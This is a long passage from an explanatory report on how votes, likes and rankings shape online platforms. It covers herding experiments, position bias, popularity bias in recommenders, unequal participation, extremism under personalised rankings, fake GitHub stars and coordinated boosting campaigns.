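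The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because the estimates of quality come from the same votes that make up the scores. If an article gets a few extra votes by chance, its score and its estimated quality both rise. The Music Lab check makes it unlikely that this explains the whole result.

These sites may have done better than the pessimistic simulations for two reasons. Both sites' formulas discount older posts, so an early lead expires, whereas popularity in the simulations accumulates forever. Users also repost good material, which gives it more than one chance. Stoddard looked at videos that became popular on Reddit in 2012 and also had more than a million YouTube views. Only 59% of them had succeeded on their first submission.

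### Can a crowd judge accuracy?

An article can appeal to Reddit's voters and still be false. Researchers have tested whether ordinary people can recognise accurate news by asking them directly.

In two experiments reported in *Fighting misinformation*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) asked about 2,000 Americans to rate how much they trusted 60 news sources. According to *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, these were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 sites that published fake news, and eight professional fact-checkers also rated them. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the public's ratings correlated at 0.90 with the fact-checkers'. All but one of the mainstream outlets scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake-news site.

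Much of this success came from familiarity. When Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who did not know a source, the crowd became far worse at telling good sources from bad. People tend to distrust outlets they have never heard of, and most fake news sites are obscure. This distrust would also penalise a careful new local paper.

Judging individual articles is harder, because a reliable outlet can publish a mistake. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had picked out for fact-checking, a more realistic test than one with obvious hoaxes. Each of 1,128 Americans rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, and half also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

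The three fact-checkers often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.62 between their ratings. When the publisher's name was shown, the average rating of eight laypeople, balanced by party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 laypeople, the correlation was 0.66. This comparison favours the crowd somewhat, because averaging the fact-checkers' ratings removes some of their individual noise, while the 0.62 compares individual fact-checkers with each other.

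Allen and colleagues also found that, given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The crowd did better on articles where all three fact-checkers agreed (at least 90%) than on those where they disagreed (between 74% and 78%).

Later work mostly supports this. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, found that paid workers could accurately judge statements about COVID-19 when the topic was new and emotive. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) cites several experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts came close to expert accuracy. Phan Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, found that crowdsourced and expert fact-checks both reduced 102 participants' confidence in false claims. This is evidence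 that crowd verdicts persuade people, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

Likes still don't measure accuracy, because whether people like a post depends on more than whether they believe it. Suppose 1,000 people see a false post claiming that vinegar dissolves kidney stones overnight, and another 1,000 see a correct notice that bin collection has moved to Thursday. The vinegar post is believed by 300 people, 60 of whom like it, as do 7 sceptics who find it funny. The notice is believed by 900 people, but only 18 like it. A vote on accuracy would put the notice far ahead, but a ranking by likes would put the vinegar post first, by 67 to 18.

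Researchers therefore have to ask about accuracy and engagement separately. *The distorting effects of producer strategies* (2024) showed people 20 news items and asked whether each was true, whether they would share it and whether they would click on it. It concluded that engagement does not reveal consumers' preferences for misinformation.

How a crowd is recruited also matters. Participants in the study by Allen and colleagues rated articles chosen for them at random, so an article's fans could not choose to rate it. Platforms have more often relied on users to flag posts they come across, which lets an organised group report accurate news that it dislikes. If a platform instead invited random users to rate a post, as a pollster does, the group would need many of its members to be invited to change the result.

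## Do approval counts make people conform?

A crowd judges best when its members judge separately, but most platforms show readers an item's running approval count before they vote. Readers may then approve of an item because others already have, which is called herding. Authors may start to write whatever gets votes. People with unusual tastes may also see less of what they like, because other people's votes determine what appears on the page.

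### Copying other raters

A website has only one history, so nobody can tell from it whether the most popular song was bound to win. The Music Lab study of 2006, reported in Salganik, Dodds and Watts's *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several histories side by side. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Participants picked songs by title and band name, rated each one they heard, and could then download it. One group saw nothing about other people's choices. The study randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

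The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal when people chose independently, by its share of downloads in the group without counts. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if a single song gets every download. They measured unpredictability as the average gap in a song's share between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 10% of downloads in one world, 3% in another and 2% in a third has gaps of 7, 8 and 1 percentage points, or 5.3 on average.

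Songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's success varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The best songs seldom did very badly and the worst seldom did very well, but almost any other result was possible. Listeners within any one world seemed to agree about which songs were good, and only comparing the worlds showed how much of that agreement came from chance early downloads.

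This kind of herding can happen without anyone's taste changing. People decide whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it, and a high count can influence either decision. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) uses a model based on the Music Lab data in which earlier downloads affect only the decision to listen. In the model, people who hear a song download it with a fixed probability. Simulations still reproduce the Music Lab experiment's main conclusions, so the counts may have influenced downloads mostly by drawing attention to songs.

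*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested more directly whether counts change judgments. For five months, the researchers randomly gave some comments on a news site a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone. MIT News reports that the experiment covered 101,281 comments on an unnamed site similar to Reddit.

The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, so a 5% chance of an upvote would rise to 6.6%. The advantage accumulated, and final scores were 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also attracted upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting them, and the two reactions cancelled out.

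A false upvote might raise a comment's score without changing anyone's mind, if it mainly attracts people who upvote everything. The researchers could check for this because they had observed the same users many times. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the altered comments drew more votes overall, but not from any particular type of voter the team could identify. The proportion of upvotes changed within subgroups of users, and he concludes that changed opinions account for at least a significant part of the effect.

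According to MIT News, the herding appeared under the topics of politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, wondered whether the asymmetry between upvotes and downvotes reflected a generally positive mood on this site.

Results from Reddit suggest that it is reasonable to ask whether approval counts make people conform. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments either one random vote or, as a control, no vote. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote before comparing them.

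| Experiment | Final score after a false upvote | Final score after a false downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No clear change in the average | 37% lower |

The difference may come from how the two sites ordered comments. Glenski and Weninger note that the earlier site sorted them by time alone, so a false vote changed a comment's displayed score but not its position. On Reddit, a vote changed both. A downvoted comment could drop out of the 200 that Reddit displayed by default, and readers who never see a comment can't correct its score. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of readers copying earlier votes from the effect of a comment losing its position. Its averages are also fragile because a few very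 high scores dominate them.

### Position and visible counts

Two newer experiments vary position and counts independently. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's "popular" feed. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants chose up to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the same posts through all ten positions and hid the upvote and comment counts from about half the participants.

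Participants picked the top post on about 36% of the screens they saw, and any given post in the lower half on about 23%. The researchers describe the drop as about 40%, but that figure is the drop in odds (the chance of choosing a post divided by the chance of not choosing it). Only 27 people said that position had influenced them. Position had no significant effect on how participants rated posts for relevance, trustworthiness or quality.

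Visible counts had no significant effect on choices or ratings in this study. But the estimate was imprecise. Showing counts could have lowered the odds of selection by 23% or raised them by 63%. Every post had already reached the popular feed, so even those with the lowest counts were successful.

Counts mattered much more in *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers assigned them at random and made the differences large. For each of four political topics, 370 Americans each chose one article from a list of ten. A first group saw no counts, and a second group, six months later, saw likes and shares that ranged from a handful to around a thousand. In the second group, top-ranked articles received 17.8% of clicks and bottom-ranked ones 7.8%. Articles with the most likes received 21%, and those with the fewest received 7.2%.

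The researchers fitted a model in which an article's attractiveness depends on its position, counts and political stance. According to the model, moving an article from the bottom to the top more than doubles its chance of a click, and changing its counts from the lowest to the highest roughly triples it. The study hid publishers' names, which probably made participants rely more on the counts than they would on a real news site. It also measured clicks rather than approval.

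Readers don't follow popularity alone when another score is available. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) had participants choose between comments that displayed popularity scores, "expert" scores, both or neither. The expert was a language model that rated each comment from 0 to 10 on principles from positive psychology, such as support for well-being. Participants chose the comment with the better expert score 50.9% of the time when they saw only popularity scores and 68.5% of the time when they saw both. The added score improved their choices by the language model's standards, but they may have just been following another number.

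### Is the ranking to blame?

Music Lab ran in two versions. In one, participants saw the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts. In the other, the songs appeared in a single column from most to least downloaded, and their success was more unequal and less predictable. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, argue that the problem comes from the order of the list, and that social influence can make a market more predictable if the site ranks by quality instead of downloads.

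In their model, each product has a quality, which is the probability that someone who tries it will buy it. The chance that the next purchase is a given product is proportional to:

visibility of its position × (initial appeal + purchases so far) × quality

Suppose half of the people who try song A buy it, and 40% of those who try song B do. Through early luck, B has 60 purchases and A has 40. The top position has a visibility of 0.6 and the second has 0.4. Ignoring initial appeal, which matters little once purchases pile up, the model gives these results:

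| How the site orders the songs | Chance that the next purchase is A | A's 40% share of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Most purchased first | 36% | Tends to fall |
| Both equally visible | 45% | Tends to rise |
| Higher quality first | 56% | Tends to rise faster |

Under all three arrangements, people prefer songs that others have bought. But only ranking by purchases protects B's lucky lead, because it also gives B the better position. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that if a site always ranks by quality, the best product's share of purchases almost surely approaches 100%.

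A ranking that maximises expected purchases from the next visitor can produce fewer purchases once later visitors are counted. In one example, such a ranking yields 0.463 expected purchases from the next visitor, compared with 0.458 for ranking by quality. Over two visitors, ranking by quality yields 0.975, compared with 0.946. Ranking by quality gives the best product the top position even though few people are drawn to it at first, and any resulting purchase makes the product more attractive to the next visitor.

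Ranking by downloads makes inequality and unpredictability worse, but it is not their only source. In the Music Lab grid, songs appeared in random order, yet showing download counts still increased both. The theorem describes the long run, and a world with a limited number of participants may end before a better song overtakes a lucky one. The model also predicts that luck will permanently determine the shares of two songs that are equally good and equally visible.

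A site also has to know which products are best. Abeliuk and colleagues estimate a song's quality as the share of listeners who download it. If 4 of 10 trial listeners and 41 of the next 90 listeners download a song, the estimate is 45%. In simulations with 50 songs, they used these estimates to choose the order with the highest expected downloads. This produced many more downloads than ranking by past downloads and, in reasonable settings, added little unpredictability.

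The estimate's weak point is its assumption that a song's quality doesn't depend on its count. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a false upvote made the next viewer more likely to approve of the comment. If songs work similarly, a lucky song will have both more listeners and a higher download rate, so its estimated quality will partly reflect luck. Collecting the first few hundred reactions without showing counts would reduce the problem.

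### What people post and leave unsaid

People may also conform because others can see what they approve of. If users withhold likes from embarrassing or controversial posts, like counts will understate support for those posts. X created a natural test of this in June 2024, when it began showing the names of people who liked a post only to the post's author.

*Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared 153,704 posts from the eight weeks before the change and the four weeks after. If fear of onlookers had been holding people back, likes should have risen for politicians, political influencers, extremists and sex workers, compared with actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers. The researchers found no detectable increase. Likes on the riskier accounts also didn't rise relative to reposts,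 which remained public.

In a separate survey of 203 X users, some people, especially those with more education and income, said they would be slightly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group averages barely differed. Four weeks may be too short for habits to change, and a nervous user might still worry about the post's author seeing their name. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that people on X were withholding many likes because others could see them.

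Authors have more at stake than voters, and they regularly learn from votes what their readers reward. *The Language of Approval* (2025) examined 11 million posts in 100 Reddit communities to find which features of writing lead to upvotes and awards, after accounting for the author's reputation, the time of posting and the community. Toxic language, overcomplicated language and a tentative style all reduced rewards. An author who wanted votes would therefore write politely and plainly, which most readers would welcome, but might also remove a "probably" from a claim that needs it. The communities' written rules mostly covered civility and formatting, so a newcomer would have to learn the rest from the votes.

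It is less clear that authors do learn. In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014) studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on CNN, Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. They trained a model to estimate a comment's quality from its text alone. They then paired authors who had similar histories and had written comments of similar estimated quality. In each pair, one author had received a high share of upvotes and the other a low share. They compared the next three comments by each author.

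After being downvoted, authors posted more, their comments got worse, and they became more likely to downvote others. If votes worked like rewards and punishments in a training experiment, these authors would have improved or posted less. Upvoted authors neither posted more nor improved significantly. Authors who received no votes were the most likely to leave.

These findings don't fit the simple explanation that voters train everyone to write alike. A community could still become more uniform if people leave when nobody there is interested in their comments. The matching also relied on a model whose quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual share of upvotes, so some downvoted comments may have been worse than the comments they were matched with in ways that readers noticed but the model didn't detect. Since 82% to 95% of all votes on these sites were upvotes, authors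 may also have learned very little from getting another one.

People seem to learn more from unusual success. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Gurjar and colleagues, which found that people who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their later posts more like the ones that had brought them attention. Specific criticism can also make people withdraw what they have said. Chuai and colleagues cite evidence that displaying a community note, a correction written by other users, on a misleading post roughly doubles the odds that its author deletes it.

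The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) that visible scores can change why people talk as well as what they say. People talk for many reasons, such as to inform, comfort or understand each other. Success at these aims is hard to measure, whereas likes, reposts and followers are exact numbers that anyone can compare. Games have similarly clear goals, but a chess player can stop caring about checkmate when the game ends. If people start to pursue a score in ordinary conversation, it can displace their original reasons for talking, a process Nguyen calls value capture.

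A nurse might post advice on dressing wounds because she wants to help people caring for relatives at home. One day she posts a joke about hospital food, which gets 4,000 likes, and a year later she posts almost nothing but jokes. She gets more likes than before, but she no longer does what she set out to do. Nguyen's argument is not an objection to a nurse who uses like counts to find out which explanations people understand, because she is treating the counts as a means to helping them.

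The work by Cheng and colleagues suggests that ordinary upvotes don't change what most commenters write, while the people in Gurjar's study changed their posts after a success. It's hard to tell from this evidence whether the people in Gurjar's study changed their aims or found a better way to pursue the aims they already had. To find out, researchers would need to ask people what they want from a conversation, both before and after they receive votes.

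### What minority tastes lose

When Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that ranking by quality leads to a monopoly for the best product, "best" means the product with the highest average chance of purchase. That average can conceal a large minority. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers are pop fans and 40% are jazz fans, and that they buy two songs at these rates after hearing them:

| Song | Pop fans who buy it | Jazz fans who buy it | All customers who buy it |
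|---|---|---|---|
| Pop song | 70% | 10% | 46% |
| Jazz song | 5% | 80% | 35% |

The pop song has the higher average, so on the theorem's assumptions it would eventually take the whole market. Only 10% of jazz fans who tried it would buy it, while 80% would have bought the jazz song. If the shop gave each group its own favourite, 74% of all customers would buy what they heard, compared with 46% if everyone heard the pop song. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that a single purchase probability is enough to describe each product.

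In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, a post's position mattered about as much as participants' interest in its topic. Participants' odds of choosing a post were 40% higher if they had said they were interested in its topic. When counts were hidden, their odds of choosing a post were 47% lower in eighth place than in first. If the two effects multiply, a post in eighth place on a favourite topic has 25% lower odds than the same post would have in first place for someone with no interest in the topic. The odds roughly doubled for posts from communities that participants visited often, which could make up for being in eighth place, but few participants came across such a post.

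Popularity can also outweigh political preference. In a study by D'Ignazi and colleagues, like and share counts alone predicted clicks better than the match between the reader's political stance and the article's. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which visible endorsements removed people's tendency to choose articles from their own side. Conformity has a benefit here because it leads people to read things they would otherwise avoid. But a small political group might not benefit if the crowd's choices pushed its own articles out of view.

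Popularity bias affects some users more than others, even with personalised recommendations, which should protect minorities better than a single list does. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) grouped the users of a film-rating site by how much they liked popular films. For each group, they compared the popularity of the films users had rated with that of the films various algorithms recommended. In an invented example, a fan of obscure films might go from films with an average of 200 ratings to recommendations with an average of 800, an increase of 300%, while a fan of blockbusters might go from 1,500 to 1,800, an increase of 20%. In the study, users with niche tastes received the recommendations that differed most from their own habits.

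Kowald, Schedl and Lex (2020) repeated the analysis with listeners on the music site Last.fm. They found a different pattern when they compared popularity, perhaps because Last.fm had many more artists than the film site had films. But the listeners with the least mainstream tastes still received the least accurate recommendations. Both studies tested algorithms on stored data, so they don't show how people would have reacted to the recommendations.

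If users accept recommended items, their choices become data for the next round of recommendations. In simulations by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), recommenders that learned from choices they had already influenced made users' behaviour more alike without making users better off. A person's history can then look more mainstream than their taste, and an algorithm that matches the history perfectly will still recommend too many popular items.

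Van Hentenryck and colleagues cite a field experiment in which popularity information benefited products with narrow appeal significantly more than those with broad appeal. Customers may adjust for the size of the potential audience, so 300 buyers impress them more for a book on beekeeping than for a thriller. This only works if customers come across the beekeeping book, which is much more likely on a shelf of gardening books than in a list of the whole shop's bestsellers.

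## Whose approval is counted?

On a site that ranks by votes, people who never vote have no influence, and the rest have influence in proportion to how often they vote. Most sites allow one like per person per post, so a heavy user can't decide a result alone. But a heavy user is more likely than a casual visitor to have voted on any given post.

### How few people take part

Most available figures concern posts and comments, because outsiders can see who wrote them, whereas many sites keep votes private. *Disproportionate Voices* (Kim and Noh, 2025) analysed 260 million comments that 6.2 million people left between 2008 and 2020 on Naver News, the site that 87% of South Koreans rely on for online news. The most active 10% of commenters wrote 50% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 15%. An average commenter in the top tenth therefore wrote about 17 times as many comments as an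 average commenter in the bottom half. These figures exclude people who never commented.

Participation was most unequal under political news and popular articles, and the inequality rose sharply during presidential elections. Frequent commenters were also more likely to write hostile comments.

Comments can be even more concentrated. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Gibson in which 1% of commenters wrote 34.5% of the comments and 10% wrote 66.8%. Even fewer people openly disagree. Of the 294,988 Facebook commenters in the French study's own data, only 7.1% ever posted a "point d'arrêt" (stopping point), roughly a comment that challenges a dubious claim, and most of those did so once. On Bluesky, a network similar to X, *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) found that active users averaged about three posts a day, but most posted rarely and some posted several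 hundred times. On the curve it fitted to one day's activity, about 34 times as many people posted at least 10 times as posted at least 100 times.

A like takes less effort than a comment, so likes may be spread more evenly among users. Uneven voting distorts a ranking only when heavy and light voters want different things. Suppose a tenth of a town forum's voters cast half of its votes, as with Naver's comments. If 70% of the heavy voters and 40% of the others favour a new cycle lane, its supporters make up 43% of voters but cast 55% of the votes, so the lane would appear to have majority support even though most voters oppose it.

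In politics, the most active people differ from the rest. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, used nationally representative surveys that asked Americans how often they visited Facebook and Twitter/X and how often they posted there about politics. People with greater affective polarization, the gap between their warmth toward their own party and toward the other, tended to post more. In 2024, X still had slightly more Democratic than Republican voters among its users, but Republicans had a modest majority when Törnberg weighted users by how often they posted. In 2020, the same weighting gave Democrats a lead of about 45 percentage points.

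These estimates don't cover likes, and they rely on people's own reports, which Törnberg converted into approximate numbers of posts. But they show that a feed's content may be a poor guide to its readers. Between the two surveys, the balance of posts on X shifted by about 50 points, far more than the balance of users did.

People also receive very unequal amounts of approval. Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, found this for likes and comments on X, YouTube and the lightly moderated network Gab, over periods from a few months to almost two decades. This doesn't show that some people vote more than others, because a few people could receive far more approval than everyone else even on a site where everyone voted equally often.

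### Who chooses to leave a rating

People who rate a film have chosen to see it and then chosen to rate it, and both choices affect its average rating. The figures below describe an invented horror film.

| Group | Five stars | Three stars | One star | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 adults picked at random, if all of them saw it | 200 | 300 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 100 people who bought a ticket | 60 | 30 | 10 | 4.0 |
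| 38 ticket buyers who left a rating | 30 | 3 | 5 | 4.3 |

The average rises from 2.4 to 4.0 because people avoid films they expect to dislike. For a horror fan deciding whether to go, 4.0 is the more useful number, because it describes people with similar taste. But it would mislead a site that used it to choose a film for everyone's front page.

In this example, the rating rises from 4.0 to 4.3 because half of the people who loved or hated the film rated it, but only a tenth of those who found it passable did. The result overstates the film's appeal even to horror fans. A similar difference in response rates could explain why middling ratings were rare on YouTube's old five-star scale, although some viewers may have treated the scale as a yes-or-no button.

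Ratings also influence who visits and rates next. Suppose two cafés both deserve an average of four stars. One starts with two five-star ratings, which attract another hundred customers who rate it accurately, and its average falls to 4.02. The other starts with two two-star ratings. Few people then try it, so its average stays near 2. An unlucky start therefore distorts the average for longer than a lucky one. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 paper by Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues on how such "endogenous crowd formation" undermines the wisdom of the crowd in online ratings, and examines a similar loop in political news.

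### When people with extreme views approve more often

This study is separate from the experiment with random like counts that D'Ignazi also led. It starts with a model in which readers arrive one at a time at a list of ten articles about the same event. Two articles come from each of five political positions, from extreme left to extreme right, and each reader holds one of the same five positions. The chance that a reader clicks on an article is proportional to:

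β^(10 − rank) × C

C is the tendency of readers with that political position to click on articles with the same political position as this one, and β measures position bias, the tendency to click on higher-ranked articles. If β is 1.09, moving up one place increases an article's chances of being clicked by about 9%, and its chances in first place are about 2.2 times those in tenth.

After clicking on an article, a reader may like or share it. The model then adds points to the article's popularity in three rankings, one each for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. The reward for active approval is η (eta), and the degree of personalisation is λ (lambda).

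| What the reader does | Points in the ranking for the reader's own group | Points in the other two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Clicks, then likes or shares | 1 + η | (1 − λ) × (1 + η) |

When λ is 0, all three rankings are the same. When λ is 1, each group's ranking ignores what the other groups do.

D'Ignazi and colleagues ran an experiment with 432 Americans in May and June 2025 to estimate how people behave. Each participant saw lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, in random order and with every article labelled left, centre or right. They clicked on one article per list, then said whether they would like or share it on social media.

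The estimate of β was 1.09, which indicates a mild position bias. Participants preferred articles that matched their own political position. Centrists chose such articles about twice as often as they would have by chance, and people at the extremes about one and a half times as often. People on the extreme left said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they clicked on, compared with about 47% for people on the extreme right and between 30% and 40% for everyone else.

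"Extreme" here describes a person's view of a single topic. Participants who called themselves moderate in general quite often took an extreme position on one of the four topics. Some of the extra approval may therefore come from ordinary people who feel strongly about one issue, rather than from committed extremists.

These differences give some readers more influence than others. With η at 100, a click from someone who likes or shares half of what they click on adds 51 points on average. A click from someone who does so 35% of the time adds 36, so the more enthusiastic reader has about 1.4 times as much influence. With a smaller reward of η = 10, the ratio is still 1.33, and with η at 0, every click counts equally.

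In the second experiment, with 1,534 participants, the rankings changed in response to what participants did. For each topic, the researchers ran three lists ranked only by clicks, with no personalisation (λ = 0, η = 0), and three with full personalisation and a large reward for likes and shares (λ = 1, η = 100). Each of the 24 lists started in random order and received about 253 visits. The table shows the average position of each kind of article, where 1 is the top.

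| Ranking | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-wing readers | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist readers | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-wing readers | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles ranked highest in the shared ranking, probably because clicks from left-wing and right-wing readers offset each other, while both groups clicked on some centrist articles. In the personalised rankings, extreme-right articles ranked highest for right-wing readers. Moderate-left articles ranked highest for left-wing readers, and even centrist articles ranked slightly above extreme-left ones.

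Left-wing and right-wing readers both clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side than they did with the shared ranking, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly. Clicks moved further from the political centre on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change. The gap between what left-wing and right-wing readers clicked on grew for every topic except gender policies.

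Since the experiment changed personalisation and the reward together, it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers varied them separately in simulations based on the first experiment, and personalisation mattered more. On every topic, personalisation alone drove the two audiences further apart than the reward alone did. It also moved clicks about as far from the centre, or further. This is plausible because the reward makes some readers' clicks count about 1.4 times as much as others', while full personalisation removes the other side's clicks altogether. If the simulations are right, the enthusiasm of people with extreme views explains the smaller part of the result.

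The statistical evidence is also weaker than you might expect from the number of participants. There were only three lists for each topic and setting, too few for a significance test that compares whole lists. The researchers compared individual clicks instead, although earlier clicks on a list influence later ones. They found the same pattern of significant results when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but grouping only reduces the influence of one data point on the next.

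It is hard to say how large the effect would be on a real platform, because participants had to click on exactly one article, all the topics were divisive, and nobody's likes were visible to friends. An η of 100 is also very high for a like. X's August weights are 0.4 for opening a post and 0.5 for liking it. If X added up actual reactions instead of predicted ones, these weights would correspond to an η of 1.25, and the more enthusiastic reader would have only 1.13 times the other's influence.

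Other features of real feeds could strengthen the loop. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a Bluesky feed that recommends academic papers, found that a post's position strongly affected the likes and reposts users gave within 30 seconds of opening the feed. In the model by D'Ignazi and colleagues, position affects only clicks. The study measured what people chose to read and did not test whether their opinions changed.

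### Bots, brigades and bought votes

When few people vote, a small group can easily manipulate the score. Suppose 2,000 people see a comment and 20 of them vote, 12 for it and 8 against. If 30 people agree in a chat to vote it down, which is known as brigading, they can move the comment's score from +4 to −26, although they make up only about 1.5% of the audience.

Other readers and the ranking can then multiply the effect of false votes. In experiments by Muchnik and colleagues and by Glenski and Weninger, one false vote could change a comment's final score by a quarter or more on average. A real brigade may do less damage per vote, because thirty sudden downvotes look more suspicious than one and may prompt other readers to defend the comment.

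Researchers have measured bought votes on GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software. Users can "star" a project, and investors sometimes use star counts to judge whether a product is viable. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two signs of fraud: accounts that starred a single project and did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at around the same time.

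About 6 million of the 326 million stars in the data, or less than 2%, were suspected fakes, and 18,617 projects had campaigns to collect fake stars. But fake stars can make up nearly all of one project's total. A project that claimed to be a blockchain application but stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109 of which were probably fake.

Some of the suspected accounts may belong to real people who joined GitHub, starred a friend's project and lost interest. To reduce such errors, the researchers ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars. Their method found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that others had already confirmed.

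Fake stars helped promote a project for less than two months and then became a liability, so they are a poor investment for a company that wants lasting users. But most of the fake stars promoted short-lived malware, and two months may be long enough for its distributors to steal from users.

Sometimes the votes become useless to the site itself, as they did on the relaunched Digg. Reuters reports that Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed its closure partly on automated accounts that undermined the voting system and partly on its failure to establish itself against larger competitors.

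High scores are also a poor guide to merit on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the account with the most karma, the site's measure of reputation, had about 235,000 points but only four posts. It concludes that such scores did not come from the normal process of posting and collecting votes. Post length had almost no relationship with upvotes.

Platforms can look for fake accounts, as the GitHub researchers did, or change how they count votes. Later sections cover voting rules that limit how many trending topics one group can claim, and Community Notes, which also has problems with very active and coordinated raters.

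### Users who boost suppressed content

Some people coordinate their approval because they think the ranking is unfair. TikTok users have encouraged each other to like and comment on videos by Black creators and posts about books by marginalised authors, because they believed the algorithm was suppressing this content. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw.

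The researchers use game theory to work out when such a campaign helps. In their model, a recommender can't learn everyone's tastes in full, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, a measure of how much of the table of ratings it accounts for. When a group of people all give one book the same rating and rate nothing else, the strength of their pattern is:

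rating × √(number of people)

Suppose 100 mainstream readers divide evenly among four bestsellers, and each gives their favourite a 5. Four other readers like only a book of poetry and also give it a 5. Each bestseller's pattern has a strength of 5 × √25 = 25, and the poetry pattern's strength is 5 × √4 = 10. If the recommender drops every pattern with a strength of 14 or less, it discards the poetry readers' preferences and recommends a bestseller to them.

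Now suppose some mainstream readers give the poetry book a 4, although they have no interest in it. The table shows the strength of the weakest pattern in the new ratings. The recommender must keep this pattern to serve the poetry readers.

| Who boosts the poetry book | Strength of the weakest pattern | Recommendation to poetry readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 | A bestseller |
| 4 people, one fan of each bestseller | 12.7 | A bestseller |
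| 20 people, five fans of each bestseller | 17.3 | The poetry book |
| 20 people, all fans of the same bestseller | 10.5 | A bestseller |

The campaign needs enough people, and it works better if their other tastes vary. When all 20 boosters love the same bestseller, the recommender mostly associates poetry with fans of that bestseller. The boost must also stay below 5, because if the boosters rated the poetry book above their own favourites, the recommender would start to offer it to them.

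Fedorova and colleagues prove that, under conditions of this kind, the campaign improves recommendations for the readers it is meant to help and makes nobody's worse. The platform can also benefit, even though the campaign is a protest against its algorithm. Its recommendations become more accurate, and if it earns money from engagement, it gains from every extra interaction.

The main proof assumes that the majority and the minority share no tastes and that the readers who need help like only one item. The boosters also need a good estimate of other people's ratings and of how much information the recommender discards. The researchers prove similar results under looser assumptions and show that small errors in the estimates don't matter. But real users would still have to guess numbers that platforms keep secret.

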